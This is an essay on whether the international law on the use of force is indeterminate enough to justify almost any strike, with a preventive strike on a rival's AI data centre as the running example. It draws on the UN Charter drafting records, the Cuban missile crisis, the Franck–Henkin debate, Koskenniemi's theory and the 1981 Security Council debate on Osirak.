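# Whether international law can justify almost any use of force: the indeterminacy critiques and preventive strikes on AI

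## The rules on force and what indeterminacy means

International law forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the permission of the United Nations Security Council. Since the 1960s, several groups of critics have argued that this ban restrains governments far less than its wording suggests. Some say the rules on force are indeterminate, meaning that they do not settle which of two opposed answers is correct. The dispute now also bears on whether a government that wanted to bomb a rival's AI data centre to prevent an expected danger could always find a legal argument for doing so.

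A government's lawyers could almost certainly write a legal justification for a preventive strike on AI. Whether other states would accept it and whether having to write it would change the government's plans are separate questions. Much of the literature is hard to follow because writers shift between these questions.

### The ban and its exceptions

The law on when a state may use force, which lawyers call *jus ad bellum*, is distinct from the law on how armies must fight. A raid can spare every civilian and still be illegal because the state had no right to launch it. Most of *jus ad bellum* rests on a few sentences in the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Under Article 2(4), members must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and from any other force inconsistent with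 the organisation's purposes.

One exception is force authorized by the Security Council, a body of fifteen states. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and under Article 42 it may respond with military action. Such decisions need nine votes, including those of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so any of the five can block them.

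The other exception is Article 51, which preserves a state's "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Council, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter.

Under these exceptions, the Council may act against a threat, while a state acting alone must, on the plain wording, wait for an armed attack. Just Security's *The United Nations Charter at 75*, an essay on the drafting history, treats Article 51, which stands at the end of the chapter on the Council's powers, as a stopgap. On this reading, a state may fight off an attack until the Council takes over, but only the Council may deal with dangers short of an attack. A strike on a data centre to remove a future danger would then be an action that the Charter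 reserves for the Council.

The Charter is only part of the law. Customary law also binds states. It is unwritten law that forms when states act consistently and believe that the law requires or permits what they do. State practice, meaning what states do and say, also guides lawyers in interpreting treaties.

Customary law adds two conditions that Article 51 does not mention. Necessity means that the state has no workable alternative to force, and proportionality means that it uses no more force than it needs to meet the attack. When Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, both governments agreed that a lawful response must satisfy these conditions. *Anticipatory Self-Defence in the Legislative History of the United Nations Charter* (1991) cites the court's 1986 judgment on this point.

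### Force before an attack

The best-known test for striking first comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the American steamer *Caroline*. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, the *Caroline* carried supplies to rebels who held Navy Island in the Niagara river. On 29 December a force from the Canadian side boarded the boat in American waters, killed at least one man, set the vessel on fire and sent it towards the falls. *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts that the American secretary of state demanded an explanation of this "outrage". Britain pleaded self-defence, and the two governments settled the matter by letter. On 24 April 1841 Daniel Webster, by then secretary of state, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

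Webster was writing for the injured side, which may explain why he made his test so strict. His formula did not end the argument about the raid. According to *The Merits of the Case*, a study of the affair, contemporaries often took sides by nationality. The English lawyer Robert Phillimore, writing in 1842, considered the raid self-defence because rebels with American artillery were firing on the British frontier day and night. One late twentieth-century historian thought the raid hardly met Webster's requirements. On Phillimore's account, the rebels were already attacking, which also makes the *Caroline* an odd precedent for striking first.

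Lawyers turned the formula into a general test all the same, and it now marks the middle step of a ladder:

- A state responds to an armed attack. The rival's missiles have landed, and the victim bombs the bases that launched them. Nobody disputes the right to do this in principle.
- A state uses anticipatory self-defence. The rival has fuelled its missiles and given the order, and the victim strikes before they fly. The attack is imminent, meaning about to happen, but has not begun. Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter allows this.
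- A state uses preventive force. The rival is building something that may make it dangerous in a few years, and the other state destroys it now. This has the least legal support.

A government that bombed a data centre because of what the models inside might make possible in two years would be using preventive force. Israel used preventive force when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, but its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the raid to the Security Council in the usual terms of self-defence. He said Israel had waited until diplomacy had run out and had timed the raid for late on a Sunday so that the workers would have left. The Council unanimously condemned the raid a week later. Blum's case was *arguable*, in that a competent lawyer could state it in legal terms, but it was not *accepted*, which would require other states, courts or most specialists to treat it as legally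 sound.

The line between the last two steps depends on what "imminent" means. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, describes two readings. On the temporal reading, the attack must be on its way. On the contextual reading, a state may also act when it has reached the "last window of opportunity" to avert the attack. A lawyer could use the contextual reading to call a distant danger imminent by arguing that the chance to stop it is about to pass. But D'Alessandra holds that on either reading the state needs evidence of a coming armed attack, and that the existence of a threat is not enough.

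### What the drafters said in 1945

The great powers' 1944 draft of the Charter did not contain Article 51. In *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51 of the Charter*, Kunz (1947) traced its addition to a diplomatic crisis at the San Francisco conference. The states of the Americas had just agreed, in the Act of Chapultepec, to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and the Latin American governments wanted an assurance that the new Security Council would not displace that arrangement.

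The American delegation therefore began drafting a clause on self-defence, and its members saw problems immediately. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record a discussion on 12 May, when the draft still referred to "aggression". Representative Sol Bloom asked whether this meant threatened or actual aggression. Leo Pasvolsky, an adviser, asked who would determine that aggression had occurred. The delegation moved on without directly answering either question.

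By 20 May the draft referred to an armed attack. Green Hackworth, the State Department's legal adviser, remarked that this greatly qualified the right of self-defence. Harold Stassen, a former governor and an influential delegate, replied that the limit was "intentional and sound", because the delegation did not want states to exercise the right "before an armed attack had occurred". In *The permissive power of the ban on war*, Ian Hurd (2016) cites this reply as the definitive American position and adds that the five powers that dominated the drafting rejected anticipatory self-defence. According to Just Security's essay, Pasvolsky told those powers during their talks that the American text would confine self-defence to armed attack, because complete freedom of action would smash the whole organisation, and nobody challenged him.

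This is strong evidence of what the Americans intended but weaker evidence of what the Charter means, since Stassen was speaking in a private meeting of one delegation and some fifty states signed the treaty. The American lawyer Oscar Schachter, whom the 1991 article cites in support of its own view, drew a different lesson from the Latin American background. He thought the drafters mentioned armed attack because of the link with Chapultepec, and that this explains why they never wrote that self-defence was *limited* to armed attack. The word "inherent" supports his reading. If states had a customary right to anticipate an attack before 1945, "Nothing in the present Charter shall impair" would be strange wording for a clause meant to abolish it.

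Opinion has since moved towards accepting anticipatory self-defence, which Stassen ruled out, though only against imminent attacks. Hurd finds that even scholars who favour a narrow reading now take this for granted. His example is Schachter, who in 1989 described strong resistance to widening self-defence beyond an attack "or threat of armed attack", as if the threat had always been part of the rule. D'Alessandra calls anticipatory self-defence controversial and open to manipulation, but still a principle of customary law.

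### Where doubt enters

The phrase "armed attack occurs" clearly covers some cases, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. In less clear cases, lawyers can disagree for several reasons, only some of which have to do with language.

The words of the rules are uncertain in borderline cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this uncertainty open texture. An attack might "occur" when the missile lands, when it leaves the launcher or when the crew receives the order. A border shooting that kills two soldiers is a use of force, but on the view defended in Just Security's essay, it is not grave enough to count as an armed attack, so the victim state must take it to the Security Council. Computer sabotage is even harder to classify.

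Lawyers who agree on the words may still disagree about the facts. After the Second World War, Germany claimed that it had attacked Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. The Nuremberg tribunal applied a test in almost exactly Webster's words and rejected the claim, finding that the German planners had at most feared an Allied occupation at some future date. So a court can reach an answer with a formula that looks vague. But the tribunal was judging a defeated state after the war and had that state's own papers. Governments that must react to a strike in the same week have no comparable evidence.

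The choice of legal materials also creates doubt. Lawyers who start from the text of the UN Charter and the records of 1945 tend to reject anticipatory self-defence, as Ian Brownlie and Hans Kelsen did, while those who start from the older customary right tend to accept it, as Derek Bowett and Humphrey Waldock did. The Vienna Convention of 1969, the treaty on how to interpret treaties, is the obvious guide to choosing between these materials. By its own terms, it covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force in 1980, so lawyers have to apply its rules to the Charter as customary law.

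Julius Stone and Anthony D'Amato conceded that Article 51 does not cover anticipatory self-defence, but argued that some force falls outside Article 2(4) in the first place. On this argument, a raid that takes no territory and topples no government is not "against" anyone's territorial integrity or political independence. D'Amato wrote about Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor, and a lawyer could apply his reasoning to a strike on a data centre with few changes. The drafting record counts against this argument. At San Francisco, the Brazilian delegate feared that a state might read the neighbouring words, on the organisation's purposes, as permission to use force unilaterally. Norway proposed a tighter text. The committee's rapporteur answered that the existing text already excluded "the unilateral use of force", apart from legitimate self-defence.

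Inside a state, a court would eventually rule on such disputes, but between states a court often cannot. Every UN member is a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice and must obey the Court's decisions in its own cases, but the Court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against its own bombing. The Americans foresaw this problem. In the meeting of 12 May, Senator Tom Connally worried that states impatient with the Council would act as a bloc. Pasvolsky replied that, worse, they could also veto the Council's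 action, and that this danger was unavoidable.

### Three claims about legal argument

The lack of a judge explains why disputes about force stay open. It does not show that both sides have an equally good case, and here it helps to pull apart three claims that critics and their opponents often run together:

1. A government can always make a legal argument for the force it wants to use.
2. The legal arguments for and against a use of force are equally good.
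3. The law has no effect on what governments do.

The first claim is about what can be argued, and it is the easiest to defend. It is also fairly weak, because a state can have a legal argument and still persuade nobody, as happened when Blum addressed the Security Council in 1981.

Only the second claim is about indeterminacy in the strict sense. To establish it, a critic has to show that nothing in the text, the drafting record or later practice favours one answer over the other. The evidence differs from issue to issue. There are serious materials on both sides of the debate over anticipation, but the rapporteur's statement strongly favours one side on whether a raid without conquest escapes Article 2(4). If the claim were true on every issue, only something outside the law, such as power or alliance, could explain why states accept some arguments and reject others.

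The third claim is about conduct, and it can be true or false regardless of the other two. Drivers ignore clear speed limits, and an unclear rule can still change behaviour. A government that cannot predict how its allies will read the law may wait for better evidence or choose a smaller target, while one that has a plausible legal argument may strike when it would otherwise have held back.

Critical legal scholars, who study how legal reasoning leaves room for political choice, claim that the law supports opposed conclusions equally well, so something other than law must decide between them. Rational-choice sceptics, who explain states' conduct by their interests, claim that states comply when it suits them and that the law adds little pressure of its own. Hurd claims that strong states can nearly always classify their wars as self-defence. He thinks the law still has an effect, because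 this legal label helps make those wars legitimate.

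## Open texture and the first claims that the ban on force had failed, 1961 to 1971

All three groups of critics came after Hart, who explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) how much a rule can settle and where it leaves cases open. He was answering people who thought that rules settle nothing. In 1962, the Cuban missile crisis forced American lawyers to decide what "armed attack" covered while their own government was pressing for action.

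### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Hart took the idea of open texture from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In a 1945 essay, Waismann imagined an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. The word "cat" works well in everyday use, but people would not know whether to apply it to this animal, because they have never needed a definition that covers such a thing. Waismann argued that however fully we define a word, some new fact could put its use in doubt.

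Hart applied this to law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car or a bus, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought a dictionary would not help, because the people who made the rule had not finished deciding what they wanted. They wanted a quiet park and were willing to keep cars out to get it, but they had not considered whether to give up some of that quiet so children could use toy cars. Once a child brings one, somebody has to decide, and the decision makes both the rule's purpose and the meaning of its words more definite.

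Some American lawyers had concluded that talk of rules is a myth and that the law is whatever courts decide. Hart called such a sceptic a "disappointed absolutist", someone who rejects rules altogether because they are imperfect. He compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings are final even when they are wrong, but the scorer and the players are still using the scoring rule. They would be playing a different game if a goal were whatever the scorer chose to call one. On this view, a judge can choose whether to allow the toy car but would be wrong to allow the bus.

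The same division applies to "armed attack". The Japanese bombing of Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is a core case. The day before is an edge case, when the Japanese carriers were sailing towards Hawaii to carry out the raid. A lawyer could credibly argue either that the attack had begun or that it had not. Japan's construction of the carriers in earlier years was plainly not an armed attack, even if its purpose was hostile.

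Hart's reply to the sceptics depends partly on a game having an official scorer, and states usually have no equivalent. But clear cases remain clear without one, as people knew what had happened at Pearl Harbor without a court ruling. Open texture thus supports only a modest scepticism about the ban on force, and Martti Koskenniemi, the best-known of the critical scholars, later argued that vague wording is not the main source of indeterminacy.

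In his last chapter, Hart asked whether international law is law when it has no legislature, no courts that can compel states to appear and no organised system of punishment. He thought the lack of punishment mattered less than people supposed, because a state, unlike a burglar, can rarely attack in secret, and the risks of war deter most governments most of the time. In his view, states' behaviour in disputes shows that they regard the rules as binding. They demand compensation for breaches, and when they break a rule themselves, they tend to hide or dispute the facts and seldom claim that the rule does not bind them. But Hart considered international law a set of separate rules and not yet a system, because it had no master rule for identifying which other rules were valid.

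Governments that hide the facts evidently believe they need a legal case. It is harder to tell whether that need ever stops them from using force, but the Cuban crisis is unusually good evidence because the participants kept notes.

### The legal case for the quarantine

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a "quarantine", under which the navy would stop ships within 500 nautical miles of the island and turn back any that carried offensive weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed within a week to remove the missiles, and the quarantine ended on 20 November.

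Kennedy's advisers had argued about the law on 19 October. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's Deputy Legal Adviser, took the notes that appear in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department thought that self-defence would justify American action, as did Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who wanted to bomb the bases. Meeker disagreed. He said that the situation in Cuba was not an armed attack on any country, and that the Soviet veto ruled out permission from the Security Council.

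He proposed relying instead on Article 52 of the Charter, which allows regional organisations to deal with threats to the peace in their own area. The Organization of American States (OAS) was such a body, and under its Rio Treaty of 1947 two-thirds of its members could recommend armed force even where no armed attack had occurred. But Article 53 requires the Security Council's authorization for any "enforcement action" by a regional body. Meeker thought the Americans could argue reasonably well that the quarantine was not enforcement action. If the Council disagreed, the veto power that prevented it from approving the quarantine would also let the United States block any vote to condemn it.

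Meeker's superior, the Legal Adviser Abram Chayes, became the main public advocate of this argument. He had not always found it convincing. Colman (2019), in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’*, shows from American and British archives that Chayes had examined a blockade of Cuba in early September, before the missiles were found. At that time he treated a blockade backed by the OAS as enforcement action under Article 53, and saw that the Soviet veto would make authorization impossible. Within two months he was defending the opposite reading. His reversal is good evidence that a capable lawyer can find an argument when the government needs one, but weaker evidence that the two readings were equally good, since he preferred the less convenient one when he was under no pressure.

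### Why Chayes avoided self-defence

The formal American case for the quarantine did not rely on Article 51, although self-defence seemed to offer an easier argument. McDougal (1963), in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*, argued that the right of self-defence had never required an actual armed attack. Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department had reasoned similarly before the crisis.

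Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962) is an unsigned government memorandum of 19 October, which Meeker may have written. It calls self-defence "a difficult argument" because of the words "armed attack", and says it would be easier to claim that the United States was acting in an emergency on behalf of a regional organisation, which could approve the action afterwards.

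Chayes gave a deeper reason in his 1974 book on the crisis. He accepted that "armed attack" might be stretched to cover some responses to an imminent attack. But if it also covered responses to a threatening deployment of weapons, with no attack in prospect, each government could decide for itself when to use force, and critics would have no standard by which to judge the decision. An Article 51 claim would therefore have suggested, in words Colman quotes, that "national discretion not international law" governed the situation.

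The Soviet Union could also have made such a claim. The United States had nuclear missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, and an American official at the UN admitted privately that the missiles in Turkey and those in Cuba were "equally legal". If installing missiles near a rival amounted to an armed attack, Moscow could have bombed the bases in Turkey in self-defence.

The archives show that officials worried about precedent mainly in connection with other parts of the American case. Australian diplomats noticed that if the bases in Cuba were an act of "aggression", the Soviet Union might one day blockade Australia for accepting American weapons. In November 1962 Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organisations, objected to the OAS argument itself. He feared that the Soviet Union would use it to send the Warsaw Pact, its own alliance, against an Eastern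 European state that was "striving for freedom". Chayes's argument avoided Article 51 and was harder for other states to copy, because it required the votes of a regional organisation, but it still set a precedent.

The separation was not perfect in public either. Kennedy's broadcast emphasised the threat of sudden mass destruction. The ambassador Adlai Stevenson described the blockade to the Security Council as "anticipatory" self-defence, according to a footnote in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), by the American lawyer Thomas Franck.

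### What the law limited

The OAS approved the quarantine on 23 October, and most American lawyers who published an opinion afterwards thought it lawful. But British government lawyers agreed among themselves that the Americans could not justify stopping other countries' ships as a peacetime blockade. Lord Dilhorne, the Lord Chancellor, doubted that the missiles were so imminent a threat that the United States had to act at once, because the American action seemed designed "to prevent the threat becoming imminent". His distinction is almost exactly the one between preventive force and anticipatory self-defence. Britain supported the quarantine anyway. Its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked Kennedy for "the best legal case" to use at the UN and at home, then told the doubtful Canadians that legal criticism was "sterile and irrelevant".

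Legal doubts would probably not have stopped Kennedy. On 22 October he told congressional leaders that if the OAS refused its support, the United States would have to impose an illegal blockade, though he might then consider declaring war. His brother Robert, the Attorney General, had earlier replied "That's all political; it's not legal" when Meeker said that a blockade would be lawful provided the OAS passed a resolution.

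The law may have had more influence on the kind of force the government used. According to the unsigned memorandum, the regional argument would be hard to maintain for an assault on Cuba. Unlike an invasion, a blockade can be reversed if the OAS later refuses to approve it. Kennedy did choose the blockade over an air strike, but the notes of 19 October record several other reasons to do so. Robert Kennedy said that a surprise strike would recall Pearl Harbor and kill thousands of Cubans, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a pause in which both powers could step back. Because the legal and political arguments both favoured a blockade, the episode cannot show how much the legal one mattered.

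Chayes himself thought the law had mattered. Opinio Juris' *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he granted that the law might give "no determinate answer", but argued that critics can still tell a persuasive justification from a specious one, and that the duty to produce a justification is a check on those who decide. Chayes was defending his own work, and the record gives better evidence that the law shaped the arguments than that it shaped the actions. Because he disliked what it would permit, he turned down a claim that his colleagues had offered him, but there is no sign that the president gave up anything he wanted.

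### Acheson's claim that law does not apply

Acheson drew the opposite lesson when he and Chayes spoke to the American Society of International Law in 1963. He said that the Soviet Union had challenged the power and prestige of the United States, and that "law simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power". He added that the survival of states was not a matter of law. This is a self-preservation claim, a claim that no legal rule can bind a state whose survival is at stake. A government that feared a rival's AI project could make the same claim.

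Acheson's claim goes further than indeterminacy, because he thought the rules did not apply at all. It fits awkwardly with his position at the meeting of 19 October, where, according to Teaching American History's record, he called self-defence "an entirely sufficient justification" and refused to make action depend on OAS approval. Perhaps he saw no conflict, since an unconditional right of self-defence leaves a government as free as having no law would. Chayes avoided Article 51 because he saw much the same freedom in it and considered that a defect.

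Acheson also had to assume that the survival of the United States was at stake. Colman considers talk of a Soviet first strike from Cuba exaggerated and notes that Kennedy worried about the November elections and American prestige. If a government may decide for itself when its survival is in danger, it can claim that danger when much less is at stake.

The French sociologist Raymond Aron put the sceptical view more lightly in his 1962 article *International Law*, recalling that Frederick the Great had seized Silesia first and left his jurists to justify it afterwards. The lawyer Brunson MacChesney worried about the consequences of such scepticism. He argued in a comment on the quarantine that states in mortal danger will act regardless of the rules, and that rules forbidding every response will only drive them outside the law. He wanted the law to allow moderate measures. That might keep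 powerful states within the rules, but only by adjusting the rules to what those states were going to do anyway.

### Franck and Henkin on whether the ban had died

Franck thought that the adjusting had gone so far that the ban was dead. He traced its death to three developments:

- Governments had learned to fight through rebels. A state that arms insurgents next door sends no army across the border, and outsiders struggle to establish who attacked first. In Vietnam, according to a study that Franck cites, both sides had immobilised the international commission's inspection teams.
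- Nuclear weapons made it dangerous to wait for the first blow, so governments claimed a right to act sooner.
- The superpowers used regional organisations to police their neighbours. President Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 and said that he wanted to help prevent "another Communist state in this hemisphere". When the Warsaw Pact invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet ambassador told the Security Council that the matter concerned only the Czechoslovak people and the socialist states.

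Franck saw behind all three a gap between the rule and what governments, especially the superpowers, took to be their interests. When the two conflicted, governments usually acted on their interests.

Although the invasion of Czechoslovakia looks like Cleveland's warning of 1962 come true, the Soviet Union hardly needed an American precedent to send in its army. It had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, six years before the quarantine. The American example did give it a better argument for invading.

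Franck mainly argued that governments break the ban when they want to. Only part of his case concerns unclear rules. It is doubtful whether aid to rebels counts as an "armed attack", but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 was a core case of force against another state's political independence.

Louis Henkin, another American international lawyer, replied in 1971 that reports of the death of Article 2(4) were greatly exaggerated. He accepted that the ban was in grave condition but objected that Franck had judged it only by its failures. Henkin thought the ban had served its purpose of setting a standard and deterring breaches. Ordinary wars between states had become rarer, and governments felt less free to start them than before 1945.

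Franck's violations are documented, while Henkin's evidence consists largely of wars that did not happen. Nuclear deterrence might explain the absence of many of those wars as well as the Charter does. But Henkin was right that counting violations is not enough to show whether the ban works, just as a count of burglaries does not show whether a law against burglary works unless one also knows how many there would have been without it.

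As one test of the ban, Henkin wrote that few people believed the United States would use force against the independence of a Latin American country, even after a "sharp local deviation", if nobody outside had "abetted" it. Hurd finds that condition more revealing than the claim. He reads Henkin as treating Soviet or other outside involvement as a sufficient legal ground for intervention, so that the ban protected Latin American states only while their policies suited Washington. This may be unfair to Henkin, who was predicting what the United States would do, not what it would be entitled to do. But even his prediction is poor evidence that the ban restrained Washington. Without a rival involved, the United States might have held back because it had no reason to act, and it could allege outside involvement whenever it wanted a reason.

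In *Force and The Charter*, Julius Stone (1974) called Franck's title misleading because Stone did not believe that the Charter had ever contained so strict a ban. He also pointed out that governments which supported "wars of liberation" claimed that the Charter permitted such wars. On this view, Franck had mistaken a disagreement about what the rule meant for the end of the rule.

Franck later moved some way in this direction. In *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force Without Prior Security Council Authorization?* (2001), he argued that the Charter system had adapted "precedent-by-precedent" to a paralysed Security Council, in part by widening the right of self-defence. He had once counted such precedents as proof that the rule was dead, but he now thought they had changed it. Neither account gives a way to tell, while a precedent is still new, whether a state has broken the rule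 or begun to revise it.

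## Koskenniemi's case that legal argument can always support both sides

Franck and Henkin disagreed about whether governments obey the ban on force, but both believed it had a meaning that governments could follow or violate. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi made a more basic challenge in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989, reissued 2005), arguing that a lawyer can always build a professionally sound argument for either side of an international dispute, even when nobody doubts what the words of the rule mean.

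Before he wrote the book, Koskenniemi practised international law at Finland's foreign ministry, often on United Nations business. In his *Epilogue (2005)*, he recalled that no academic book had captured his experience of legal argument there as strict in form but politically open-ended. Varga, in *Koskenniemi and the International Legal Argument as Founded in the Law's Ontology*, repeats an example from the epilogue. If Koskenniemi's superiors had asked him what the law was and he had told them where Finland's interests lay, they would have been baffled and would not have consulted him again. He had learned from his training how to frame the legal answer they wanted, but that training did not determine which answer he should give.

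### Two demands that conflict

Koskenniemi finds two demands in the expectation that international law be more than politics. The first, which he calls concreteness, is that a rule must reflect what states do and want. If it doesn't, the rule is utopian, and the lawyer defending it is only stating a private morality. The second, normativity, is that a rule must also bind states that would rather act differently. A lawyer who ignores this second demand only describes what powerful states do and becomes their apologist.

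Lawyers meet the two demands with opposite kinds of argument. An *ascending* argument works up from states to a rule, which is law because governments have agreed to it or have long behaved that way. A *descending* argument works down from a standard above states, such as justice or the needs of the international community, to what a particular government must do.

In Critical Legal Thinking's *Martti Koskenniemi* (2017), the political scientist Jean-François Thibault traces the conflict to liberal political theory. Liberals hold that social rules come from people's own choices and that no higher moral order exists, yet they also hold that the rules bind people who later change their minds. Koskenniemi dates this doctrine to the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, when European thinkers were losing faith in a single religious and moral order. International lawyers adopted it, replacing individuals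 with states.

A treaty shows why the two kinds of argument are hard to combine. Suppose a government signs one and later wants to escape it. If the treaty binds the government because it consented, it is hard to see why the treaty still binds once the consent has gone. The other party will reply that states must keep their promises whatever they now want. That is a descending argument, so the reluctant government can ask where the rule about promises comes from. If states have all accepted the rule, the other party is relying on consent again and has the same problem. If the rule is simply just, the reluctant government can dismiss it as the other party's own morality. Jean d'Aspremont (2006) thinks Koskenniemi exaggerates, but he accepts in *Uniting Pragmatism and Theory in International Legal Scholarship* that a theory of consent must ultimately rely on a rule to which nobody consented.

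Customary law has a similar difficulty. Conduct alone does not prove a duty, since governments do many things from habit or convenience. A belief that the law requires the conduct might prove one, but lawyers mostly have to infer that belief from what governments do, so they are still relying on conduct.

If a legal claim rests on one ground, an opponent can attack it from the other. A claim based on consent or practice looks like an apology for power, and one based on justice looks utopian. Critical Legal Thinking quotes Koskenniemi's 1989 conclusion that this flexibility makes international law "useless as a means for justifying or criticizing international behavior".

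### Clear rules and opposed answers

Koskenniemi finds indeterminacy even in easy cases like the bus, whereas Hart's open texture comes from the meaning of words and affects only hard cases like the toy car. In the passages of his 2005 epilogue that Varga quotes, Koskenniemi argues that international law would remain indeterminate even with "no semantic ambivalence whatsoever", because it rests on contradictory premises. A lawyer can defend even "deviation from a clear rule" by appealing to the reasons behind the rule, by preferring another rule or an exception, or by interpreting the rule in the light of some standard of value.

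Suppose a driver takes a bus into Hart's park to rescue people from a fire. Her lawyer will accept that a bus is a vehicle but argue that the council banned vehicles to protect visitors, and that she was protecting them. Similarly, a government's lawyer can concede that no armed attack has occurred and still argue that Article 51 exists so that states can survive.

Koskenniemi would not expect better drafting to make the law less indeterminate, because a definition is one more rule that needs a justification and admits exceptions. The UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression in 1974. Iraq and Uganda cited it in 1981 after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, but Israel still claimed self-defence.

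Koskenniemi put the point most plainly in a February 2026 interview with Konstantin Kipp in *The Difficult Target*. He said that every rule needs a justification that refers in the end either to state sovereignty or to something outside it. Whichever of these an opponent chooses, he said, there is already a way to challenge it.

Von Bernstorff (2006), in *Sisyphus was an international lawyer*, notes that Koskenniemi drew on modern linguistics for the idea that a legal concept takes its meaning from the scheme in which it appears. Sovereignty, for example, can be seen as an authority that states already have, from which international law derives its own, or as a set of powers that international law grants to states and may change. Hans Kelsen described both views in the 1920s and considered them equally valid, but he thought a scholar should choose one openly and keep to it. Koskenniemi thinks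 nobody can keep to one, because practically every legal doctrine already relies on both.

Koskenniemi drew on the work of the American scholar David Kennedy, who published a parallel study, *International Legal Structures*, in 1987. Kennedy sorted legal arguments into "hard" ones, which appeal to a state's consent, and "soft" ones, which appeal to something beyond it. In *Entre a apologia e a utopia*, the Portuguese version of a summary he first published in 1990, Koskenniemi names Kennedy's writings as his main inspiration. The two had met in Geneva in their early thirties. Kennedy recalls in *Last Treatise* that both felt the intellectual tradition behind their field had come to an end.

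### The argument over Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France was building for Iraq. The raid killed a French engineer. The UN Security Council (1981) began debating it on 12 June. The debate closely follows Koskenniemi's pattern, though none of the speakers used his terms.

Blum, Israel's ambassador, called the raid "an elementary act of self-preservation" and said Israel had exercised its inherent right of self-defence. He said Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and would soon have 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb. This is an ascending argument, which starts from a state's interest in survival. On its own, it would have been easy to dismiss as an excuse, and Blum turned at once to the purposes of the Charter. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, by then president of the International Court of Justice,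 who had called it a "travesty" of those purposes to make a defender wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. He also quoted a book co-written by Nicholas Katzenbach, who had pressed the self-defence argument inside the Kennedy administration in 1962.

Uganda's delegate, Olara Otunnu, answered at the UN Security Council's meeting of 15 June 1981 that a few well-chosen commentators could not replace the law. He said that Article 51 required an armed attack, and that a research centre some 1,000 kilometres from Israel was not one. He said Israel also failed the *Caroline* test, because its prime minister had admitted to months of planning and rehearsal, which left plenty of time for deliberation. Otunnu compared Israel's claim to Germany's plea at Nuremberg about the invasion of Norway. His argument was mainly descending, since it held that the rule bound Israel whatever Israel feared. But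 he also cited practice, saying he knew of no case in which the Council had accepted self-defence without a prior armed attack.

Blum replied on 19 June that Otunnu's strict rule was unrealistic, which in Koskenniemi's terms is a charge of utopianism. He told the UN Security Council (1981) that the *Caroline* affair took place 108 years before Hiroshima and that applying it to a nuclear threat was absurd. He argued that the right of self-defence had not changed, but its scope had grown with the power of weapons. He quoted the American judge Stephen Schwebel, who had said that ruling out all anticipatory self-defence was "an interpretation that does not comport with reality". He also cited Myres McDougal's article on the Cuban quarantine, in which McDougal objected that a strict reading would turn threatened states into "sitting ducks".

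Other delegates answered with what amounts to a charge of apology. If the scope of self-defence grows with each government's fears, it no longer limits anyone. Ireland's delegate told the UN Security Council that Israel was openly claiming a right to act in the same way again, and called this "deeply worrying". Otunnu asked what would stop a leader facing an election from bombing a neighbour's nuclear plant to impress the voters. Niger's delegate told the Council that an avowed fear of a future Iraqi bomb could not justify the attack.

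The Council heard from a neutral judge of the danger who could have helped to settle that disagreement. Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, testified on 19 June that his inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material in January. To make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor's core with uranium, and an inspector would have seen it. Blum replied that the inspectors came no more than three or four times a year, gave notice, and could examine only what Iraq had declared. Iraq could reject individual inspectors and had shut them all out in November 1980. Blum also asked why Iraq had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when its supplier had offered a safer kind. He argued that a state in danger could not rely on an international body's judgement and had to judge for itself.

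The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, argued more narrowly that Israel had reason for concern about Iraq but had not exhausted its diplomatic options. This is an argument about necessity, and it leaves open whether a state may ever strike first at a nuclear programme. Blum had already answered it a week earlier, when he told the Council that Israel's diplomatic efforts had failed, and the debate could have continued this way indefinitely.

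### The Council's decision

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted on 19 June for *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned Israel's raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The resolution called on Israel to refrain from any such attack in future and to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, and it considered that Iraq had a right to redress. It also recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of all states to develop technological and nuclear programmes. A government could cite those words today if a rival bombed its data centre.

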